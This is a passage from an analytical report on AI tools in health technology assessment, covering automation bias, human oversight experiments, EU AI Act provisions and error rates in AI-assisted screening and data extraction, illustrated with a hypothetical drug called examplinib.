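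The wording of a prompt may also influence the answer. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) examines a similar problem, in which patients who state a preferred diagnosis may steer a model towards it. A prompt that asks for evidence of examplinib's benefits might similarly steer a model towards a favourable answer.

To detect whether a company has reported results selectively, assessors need an analysis plan written in advance and a record of every prompt and result, including the discarded ones. The EU General Principles ask companies to keep their prompts, but a file containing only the final prompt would not reveal the discarded ones. Oversight within the company offers little protection, because the person overseeing the tool may also choose the result.

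### The bias-reduction argument

EU law partly relies on human oversight to prevent discrimination. *Better together*, an article on oversight and fairness under the EU AI Act, traces the link between fairness and human intervention to two Court of Justice rulings, one on airline passenger data and the other the *SCHUFA* ruling on credit scores. Applied to HTA, the argument has four premises:

1. An AI tool can introduce bias into an assessment.
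2. A human reviewer can notice that bias.
3. A reviewer who notices it will correct it.
4. The reviewer will not add as much bias as they remove.

If all four are true, oversight makes the assessment less biased. AI can clearly introduce bias, but a particular tool may be unbiased or biased in an unexpected direction. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models on paired résumés to see whether they treated Black and white applicants differently. Every model released in 2024 or later either showed no significant gap or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3 percentage points. A reviewer who assumed these models were biased against Black applicants and corrected for it would have made the results less fair.

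The other three premises depend on how people behave, and there is more evidence against them.

### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to accept a tool's wrong suggestion, such as a "low risk of bias" rating for a flawed trial. It can also lead a reviewer to overlook something because the tool didn't flag it, such as a trial that the tool left out. Following a tool that is usually right is often sensible, but the danger is that people keep trusting it when it is wrong.

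*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the product credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

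*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them much more likely to decide correctly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI. The article also reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify. In HTA, automation bias may therefore be worse for judgements about trial quality than for extracted numbers.

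Some evidence from real clinics suggests that doctors do not simply copy AI. The randomised trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of doctors with and without help from a chatbot and found no detectable difference. This suggests that the doctors kept to their own reasoning, but it does not show whether they would have caught a wrong suggestion.

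### Do people correct biased recommendations?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied this question with 1,411 people who worked in human resources (HR) or banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). Each participant chose between two applicants 12 times. The HR staff hired people to add up numbers, and the bankers lent money to people who could choose whether to repay it. The applicants were real people who had already done these tasks, and participants earned more if they chose well.

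Some participants decided alone. Others used either a generic AI tool that gave men and Germans higher grades or a "fair" tool that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told those using a tool which one they had.

Without AI, participants slightly favoured women. The generic tool shifted their choices towards men and Germans, and among male participants it turned a preference for women into a preference for men. Human review therefore did not stop the tool's bias from affecting decisions. The fair tool removed the gender bias, but German participants remained biased against Italians.

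Participants followed the two tools equally often and rated them as equally fair, even though they had been told that the generic one could lead them to discriminate. Even when a tool strongly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues attribute this to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than to automation bias, in a conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

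The table shows the average performance of the applicants whom participants chose and of those whom the tools recommended.

| Measure | No AI | Generic tool | Fair tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums solved by applicants the HR staff chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums solved by applicants the tool recommended | – | 64.8 | 61.2 |
| Points repaid by applicants the bankers chose | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
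| Points repaid by applicants the tool recommended | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |

The participants who had the generic tool thus absorbed some of its bias and lost most of the benefit of its better predictions. However, they had little information they could use to correct the tool, and without AI they did no better than picking applicants at random. An HTA reviewer who has the original trial paper is much better able to correct an AI tool's errors.

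In interviews, 13 of the participants generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. An employee of examplinib's maker might feel the same pressure when an AI tool's error helps the company.

People followed AI much more closely in an American experiment. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations. In each scenario, they had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Four were similarly qualified, and the fifth was unqualified, to disguise the study's purpose. Participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often when they had no AI or a neutral tool. When the tool favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. Wilson says in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that people accepted the AI's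 biases unless the biases were obvious.

The 55% and 90% figures measure different things, and the tasks also differed. In the American experiment, the main candidates were about equally good, so participants had little reason to reject the tool's choice. Borderline judgements in HTA are similar. If a trial could reasonably be rated as having a low or moderate risk of bias, a reviewer may accept whichever rating the tool suggests. If the tool always suggests the rating that favours examplinib, many small, reasonable decisions could add up to a biased assessment.

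Kaya and Bogers (2026) point out that few studies of hiring have compared the fairness of decisions made by people, by AI, and by both together. A recent experiment on parole had a more encouraging result.

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix et al., 2026), 48 non-experts made parole decisions. Their decisions were less biased by sex and ethnicity when they saw AI recommendations with a chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias than when they decided alone. The charts made decisions only marginally fairer than the recommendations alone. The researchers had balanced the recommendations and generated the charts at random, so the experiment shows that balanced advice can reduce people's own bias, but not that people can correct a biased tool.

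### How well does this evidence apply to HTA?

These experiments tested individuals making quick decisions about job applicants, borrowers, prisoners or patients. As with Green's evidence, HTA differs because several organisations examine a dossier over months. Reviewers can also consult the original papers, so a biased survival estimate should be easier to find.

Screening resembles the experiments more closely, because a reviewer may judge thousands of abstracts in a few days and never learn which decisions were wrong. The evidence is least informative about the selective choice of analyses, since none of these studies tested whether an outside reviewer could detect that a company had submitted the best of several AI-assisted analyses.

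### Would better reviewers solve the problem?

Training and experience help, but they are not enough on their own. Even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that AI recommendations changed how much evidence people required before making a decision, even when their performance stayed the same. Experts were better than novices at telling cases apart, but their evidence thresholds shifted just as much. An assessment body that measured only its reviewers' accuracy could miss this effect.

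Some training may reduce particular biases. In the résumé experiment, people who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were up to 13% more likely to select candidates who did not fit the stereotypes. It is unclear whether a similar exercise would help someone judge clinical trials.

Independence is probably more useful. *Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that meaningful oversight requires competence and independent judgement, not just a person's presence. The paper is conceptual and does not test this, but the principle is easy to apply. A reviewer could rate examplinib's main trial before seeing the tool's rating, then explain any disagreement. If two reviewers both start from the tool's rating, their judgements are less independent than they seem.

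Members of a diverse committee may notice different problems. A patient might ask why a summary omits fatigue, while a statistician might question the choice of trials. The Joint Research Centre's participants tended to favour applicants of their own nationality, which suggests that a mixed group could offset some individual preferences. But diversity helps little if every member reads the same incomplete report, such as one from which an AI tool has removed two unfavourable trials.

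### Testing the tool and the reviewer

Testing the tool can reveal patterns that are invisible in individual cases. Assessors could adapt the paired résumés used in hiring research by giving a screening tool 200 pairs of abstracts that are identical except that one reports a benefit from the drug and the other reports none. The tool should treat both versions the same. If it keeps 190 of the favourable abstracts but only 170 of the others, a reviewer reading a normal batch would probably never notice that 10-percentage-point gap.

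A test like this can be used without guessing the direction of the bias, but it detects only the kind of bias it was designed to find. It also does not stop a company from running a fair tool several times and choosing the best result. Accuracy estimates for small groups are also imprecise. If a tool is right for 14 of 20 patients in a group, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 46% to 88%.

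Removing sensitive characteristics from a tool is not always a good remedy for bias. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the models without gender and nationality had a measured accuracy of 84.5%, compared with about 91% to 92% for the generic models. A drug's effect may differ by sex or ancestry, so hiding that information could make an estimate worse for the patients that hiding it was meant to protect.

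Reviewers can also undo the benefits of a fair tool, so assessment bodies should test the two together. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece by researchers, makes a similar case. The researchers acknowledge that oversight sometimes works, as when child welfare experts corrected faulty algorithmic advice. But in their experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions, giving people clear guidance on when to override a tool, and showing them data on their performance and possible biases.

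An assessment body could test human oversight by adding known errors to a batch of AI output and counting how many its reviewers correct. It should include errors in both directions, since reviewers who correct only those that make examplinib look worse would bias the result in its favour. Without such a test, a faulty tool may seem acceptable because a person oversees it, which is the risk Green warns of.

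### Article 4a and sensitive data

Testing for unequal performance can require sensitive data. To check whether a tool reads hospital notes less accurately for an ethnic minority, an analyst must know which patients belong to that minority. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include health data, genetic data and ethnic origin. Sex and age are not special categories by themselves, but the medical records needed for a test usually contain health data.

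In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council added Article 4a to the EU AI Act. It allows organisations, in exceptional cases, to use such data to detect and correct bias. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to do this. Article 4a extends the permission to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. It could therefore cover a tool that extracts data from patients' notes for examplinib's dossier, even if the tool is not high-risk.

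For this wider group, the use must be strictly necessary to address possible biases that are likely to affect people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The organisation must also meet these conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective;
- technical measures limit re-use and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes;
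- only authorised people can see the data, and the organisation documents their access;
- no other party receives the data or gains access to them;
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- its records explain why it needed the sensitive data.

Article 4a states that this wider permission "does not create any obligation" to look for bias. Article 10 does require providers of high-risk systems to look for it, but only from December 2027 at the earliest. If examplinib's data extraction tool is not high-risk, the AI Act allows its provider and the company to test it for ethnic bias under these conditions, but does not require either to do so.

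Article 4a matters little for a tool that screens published papers, because testing such a tool seldom requires patients' records. The article could allow the company to run a test on the hospital notes, but not to pass the sensitive data to assessors. Assessors would have to rely on the company's reported results, and nobody could rerun the test on the same data after the company deleted it. The company should therefore keep a record of the test method, the size of each group and the error rates, without identifying any patient.

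## How well do reviewers catch AI errors in evidence reviews?

Reviewers who check an AI tool's work still leave errors, about as many as people make when they work without AI. In a comparison within six real systematic reviews, 9.0% of the data were wrong or missing after a person checked the AI's extraction, compared with 11.0% when people did all the work. Studies usually count the errors that remain at the end, so the share of AI errors that reviewers catch is less clear.

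### How often people make mistakes without AI

Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020), in *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, analysed 25 reviews in which pairs of people had screened 139,467 records. Individual reviewers' decisions on abstracts differed from the final list of studies 10.76% of the time, and the rate varied from about 6% to 21% between clinical areas. About 18% of records went on to full-text reading and only 5.5% made the final list, so more than half of the errors were probably harmless ones in which a reviewer kept a paper that later proved ineligible. Wang and colleagues could not count the papers that both reviewers wrongly excluded, because those papers were dropped from the review.

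Wrongly excluding studies can change a review's conclusions. In *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews*, the missed studies would have substantially changed the combined results in three of seven screenings done by one person. One inexperienced reviewer missed 11 of 19 studies. That was exceptional, as the median share of studies missed was 5%, according to *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools*.

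Data extraction is also error-prone, even with a second check. In the randomised trial *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024), 100 postgraduate students extracted results from published trials. Double-checking reduced the share of drug trials with extraction errors from 65% to 45%. HTA analysts may do better than students, and rates per trial look high because each trial contains many figures.

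### Extraction by AI, checked by a person

The best evidence on AI data extraction checked by a person comes from *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025). The study used six reviews that were already under way to compare a process that relied on people alone with one in which a version of Claude extracted the data and a person then verified them. Assessors who did not know which process had produced the data judged 9,341 items from 63 studies.

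| Measure | AI, then a human check | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing data | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Share of the available data found | 89.4% | 86.5% |

The difference in major errors could easily be due to chance. The AI-assisted process saved a median of 41 minutes per study, although the researchers found it hard to track time consistently. If the same rates applied to the 400 figures in examplinib's 40 papers, the AI-assisted process would leave about 36 errors (10 major), compared with 44 (11 major) for people working alone. The company would save roughly 27 hours.

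The 9.0% figure does not measure how well the checkers caught errors, because it also depends on how many errors the AI made. They corrected only a quarter of the errors if the AI originally got 12% of the data wrong, but 70% of them if it got 30% wrong. The models, Claude 2.1 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are several generations old, so a current model would probably make fewer errors for a checker to find.

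Omissions were the most common error in both processes, and they are hard to catch. A reviewer can check a wrong number against the paper in seconds, but to find a missing one they may have to read the whole paper, which takes nearly as long as extracting the data. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping* classified 164 errors by OpenAI's o3-mini. Half were omissions, and only 14 were invented data.

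Newer models seem to have a milder form of the same weakness. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro*, most problems were incomplete answers, such as an average without its range. More seriously, the models sometimes matched a surgical technique to the wrong operation.

Omissions can bias an assessment if they follow a pattern. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?*, a blinded two-year evaluation, covered 51,352 extracted data points. The AI's extractions had a median accuracy of 100% but a median completeness of 92%. Completeness was lower for studies with several subgroups, dense data or non-significant findings. If a tool leaves out the trials' non-significant results, examplinib may look more effective than it is, even if every number in the table is correct.

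### Economic models

There is much less evidence on how well people check AI-built economic models. NICE reviewed 25 publications on generative AI in economic evaluation, 18 of them primary studies. More than 90% of the 25 were conference abstracts from 2024 by commercial authors, and NICE warned of a high risk of bias. An update, *Developing best practice for generative AI in health economic evaluation* (2025), still called for confirmatory research.

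NICE's own tests show why model errors can be hard to catch. In one, the firm Value Analytics Labs used an AI tool to rebuild an American model of the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab and adapt it to the UK. The rebuilt model estimated a cost of $360,000 per QALY, compared with $236,000 in the published model. The likely cause was a difference in the basic costs for each age group. The firm judged the model fit for purpose and continued, because its main aim was to test the adaptation.

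The reviewers could see that gap because they already had the right answer. The adapted version estimated £190,000 to £250,000 per QALY, but NICE could not establish how accurate it was because the reviewers had no equivalent UK model to compare it with. A company building a new model of examplinib would have the same problem, and checking the code line by line, as NICE recommends, would not solve it.

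The time savings are uncertain too. NICE's partners built one model in 24 minutes of computing time, but NICE did not measure how long people spent supervising and checking. *Generative AI in Health Economic Modelling*, a targeted review of peer-reviewed studies, found none that reported the expert time needed to write the prompts and design the process.

### Five missing studies among 5,000 abstracts

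Suppose a search for examplinib retrieves 5,000 abstracts, of which 100 are relevant. An AI tool keeps 600 records, including 95 of the relevant ones, and excludes 4,400, including the other five. Its sensitivity, the share of relevant studies it finds, is 95%. This is realistic, since the tools in the two-year evaluation had sensitivities of 89% to 98% at this stage.

If reviewers check only the 600 records that the tool kept, they can remove irrelevant papers but cannot recover the five missing ones. If they also read a random 10% of the exclusions, or 440 records, they have about a 41% chance of finding at least one of the missing papers. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 45% of the exclusions.

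Even if the sample of 440 contains no relevant studies, the tool could still have missed up to about 30, at 95% confidence. The usual shortcut for estimating this limit is to divide three by the sample size, which gives an error rate of up to 0.7%, or about 30 of 4,400. If the tool had missed 30 studies and found 95, its sensitivity would be only 76%.

The following table compares the work involved, assuming that reading an abstract takes 0.9 minutes, an estimate that Wang and colleagues cite, and that each person misses 5% of the relevant abstracts they read. A record goes on to full-text reading if any person or the tool votes to keep it.

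| What people check | Abstracts read | Hours | Relevant studies still missing, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the records the tool kept, at full text | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| A random 10% of exclusions as well | 440 | 7 | 4.5 |
| A random 45% of exclusions as well | 1,980 | 30 | 2.9 |
| All exclusions, by one person | 4,400 | 66 | 0.25 |
| Everything, by two people without the tool | 10,000 | 150 | 0.25 |

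One person and the tool thus do as well as two people, in less than half the time. But this depends on the person and the tool making unrelated mistakes. If the person knows that the tool has rejected every record they are reading, automation bias may make them less careful. If they then miss half of the relevant abstracts, 2.5 studies will still be missing. Mixing the 600 kept records back in, so that the person cannot tell which records the tool rejected, would take another nine hours but would probably be worth it.

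### Choosing how to check

Full double review is the safest choice for screening, and in its manual NICE already expects more than one reviewer to assess each record. AI can also be an extra reviewer instead of replacing a person. Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*, tested GPT-5 alongside two people reading full papers. Adding AI this way saves no reading time, but it may recover studies that both people would have missed. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) reports that language models flagged human errors that could otherwise have led the review to miss some evidence.

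Sampling takes little effort, but reviewers need to decide in advance what they will do if they find an error. In the examplinib case, finding one relevant paper among the 440 would suggest that about ten are missing overall, which would justify reading the rest.

Reviewers can find more errors per hour by checking the riskiest outputs than by checking a random sample. The commentary *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice* recommends checking borderline studies, the main results of influential trials and risk-of-bias judgements. It is about a tool called Quicker, which extracted numbers with only about 72% precision. A targeted sample cannot be used to estimate the error rate among unchecked records, so a small random sample is still useful.

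In **independent extraction**, a person extracts the data without seeing the AI's answers, and someone then compares the two sets. This protects against automation bias and can reveal omissions, because an item that appears in only one set stands out. It is slow, however. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate of 53 minutes per paper, or about 35 hours for examplinib's 40 papers, before anyone settles the disagreements. In the study by Gartlehner and colleagues, the two processes agreed on only 77.2% of items, which left more than 2,000 differences. A company could reserve independent extraction for survival and other results that most affect the economic model.

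**Validation before use** means testing the tool on part of the review and relying on it for the rest if it does well enough. Two people might screen the first 1,000 abstracts, which would take 30 hours, and compare their decisions with the tool's. Those abstracts would contain only about 20 relevant studies, too few to estimate the tool's sensitivity precisely. If the tool found 19, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to almost 100%.

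The Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR) is testing AI tools in about 15 Cochrane review updates, and Cochrane planned to report results in late 2026. Cochrane chose two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions. In *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, Gartlehner discloses an institutional conflict of interest: the research institute RTI International, one of Gartlehner's two affiliations, has invested in Nested Knowledge.

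CESAR sets its performance limits in advance. According to Flemyng, in *Right tool, right job*, it will stop using a screening tool if the measured sensitivity is below 80%, or if the upper bound of the 95% confidence interval is below 95%. For extraction, the measured sensitivity must be at least 92%. Neither process in the earlier extraction study reached that level, if the two studies measure sensitivity the same way, so the limit may be stricter than what people achieve in practice.

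### What RAISE accepts

The definitions below of RAISE's five tiers come from the 2026 version, which Cochrane reproduces. The examples come from Cochrane, a talk by Flemyng and Lenkewitz, and Nested Knowledge's customer guide.

| Tier | What reviewers must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable for use | Acknowledge and account for limitations and biases | Suggesting extra search terms |
| Human verification required | Check the output carefully, usually by reading all of it | Drafting text with a language model |
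| Requires validation within the review | Show that the tool performs well enough in this review | Screening, data extraction and quality assessment |
| Exploratory and supplementary use | Refine the output extensively, or use it only in addition to established methods | Building a search strategy |
| Not acceptable for use | Do not rely on the output | Combining results across studies with a language model |

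The tiers depend on the task and the type of tool. A rule-based program that suggests search terms is in the top tier, but Flemyng writes that all tools based on language models currently require "mitigations". Reviewers must either verify the output or validate the tool within their review.

According to Flemyng, reviewers meet the oversight requirement if they take responsibility for choosing the tool, demonstrate that it will not compromise the review and report how they used it. A person does not have to read each of the 4,400 exclusions if validation supports relying on the tool. This fits NICE's position statement, but it is less certain that a company relying on validation alone would comply with the EU General Principles.

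Since there is no agreed threshold for acceptable performance, Flemyng advises reviewers to set their own before they test a tool. Otherwise, a team that hoped for 95% sensitivity and measured 88% could decide afterwards that 85% was enough.

### Can anyone test whether oversight complies with the law?

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to test compliance with Article 14 of the EU AI Act. Article 14 probably doesn't cover most HTA tools, but an assessment body would face the same choice between methods if it wanted to know whether a company's "capable and informed" reviewer was effective.

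A checklist takes less work. An auditor might ask whether the reviewer has had training, knows about automation bias and can overrule the tool. An analyst with less than ten seconds for each abstract could satisfy all three items and still miss most of the errors. Langer and colleagues warn that a checklist can lead people to assume compliance without showing that the oversight works. Adding an item on working time would help, but it is not obvious when the list would be complete.

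The alternative is an experiment, such as planting errors for the reviewer to find. If the consultancy planted 20 errors among the 400 figures extracted for examplinib and the analyst corrected 18, the measured detection rate would be 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The planted errors should include omissions as well as wrong digits, or the test will be too easy.

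*Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025) tested whether a language model, rather than a person, could catch errors planted in data from ten sources. The errors were wrong dates, swapped columns and rows, and unrelated text. The model caught two of about 60 wrong entries and cited page numbers to support some of those it approved. Current models may do much better, but a company that wants one AI tool to check another should first test the checker with planted errors.

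Experiments take expertise and money, and the results may not apply to another task. An organisation may also have to repeat them when its tool or staff change, which would be hard for a small consultancy. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. They also point out that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could justify it in hindsight.

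### Is it still worth checking every step?

The case against mandatory review of every step is that people may now be less accurate than AI. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* tested the AI system otto-SR against graduate-level researchers. In screening, otto-SR found 96.7% of the relevant studies, while the researchers found 81.7%. Its data extraction was 93.1% accurate, compared with 79.7% for the researchers. In reproducing and updating 12 Cochrane reviews, otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the originals. In the new analyses, results became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in one.

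Checking can make a good tool's output worse, because reviewers sometimes change correct answers. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of a tool's errors but wrongly changes 2% of its correct figures. If the tool gets 70 of 1,000 figures wrong, the reviewer fixes 35 and introduces about 19, so the total falls to 54. If a better tool gets only 20 wrong, the reviewer fixes 10 and introduces about 20, so the total rises to 30. Under these assumptions, review adds more errors than it removes once the tool's error rate is below about 4%. Reviewers could then spend their time on questions that AI handles less well, such as whether examplinib's trial used the right comparator.

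The main reply is that published accuracy figures may be too optimistic. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, examined 229 studies covering 440 tests of language models. In 99.8% of the tests, the researchers who ran them did not report fixing the test data before refining their prompts. Without that safeguard, they may have adjusted the prompts until the model did well on those particular papers. For example, in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, the best AI result on the data used to choose the prompts was 100% sensitivity, compared with 77.5% for the best human. The researchers then tested the best combinations on a much larger set.

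Good average performance also does not guarantee good performance in a particular review. Some errors matter more than others, so a reviewer who introduces ten trivial mistakes but restores one pivotal trial has improved the assessment. If many companies use the same tool, it may make the same mistake in all their dossiers, whereas different human teams are less likely to miss the same study. The otto-SR researchers themselves had two people verify the tool's output before they recalculated the Cochrane results.

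These replies justify testing tools and checking the most consequential outputs, but not reading everything indefinitely. A sensible rule for examplinib would require a person to check every survival result and every risk-of-bias judgement. It would also require an independent reader to screen all the abstracts until the tool had passed a test with far more than 20 relevant studies, and to resume screening if the supplier replaced the underlying model.
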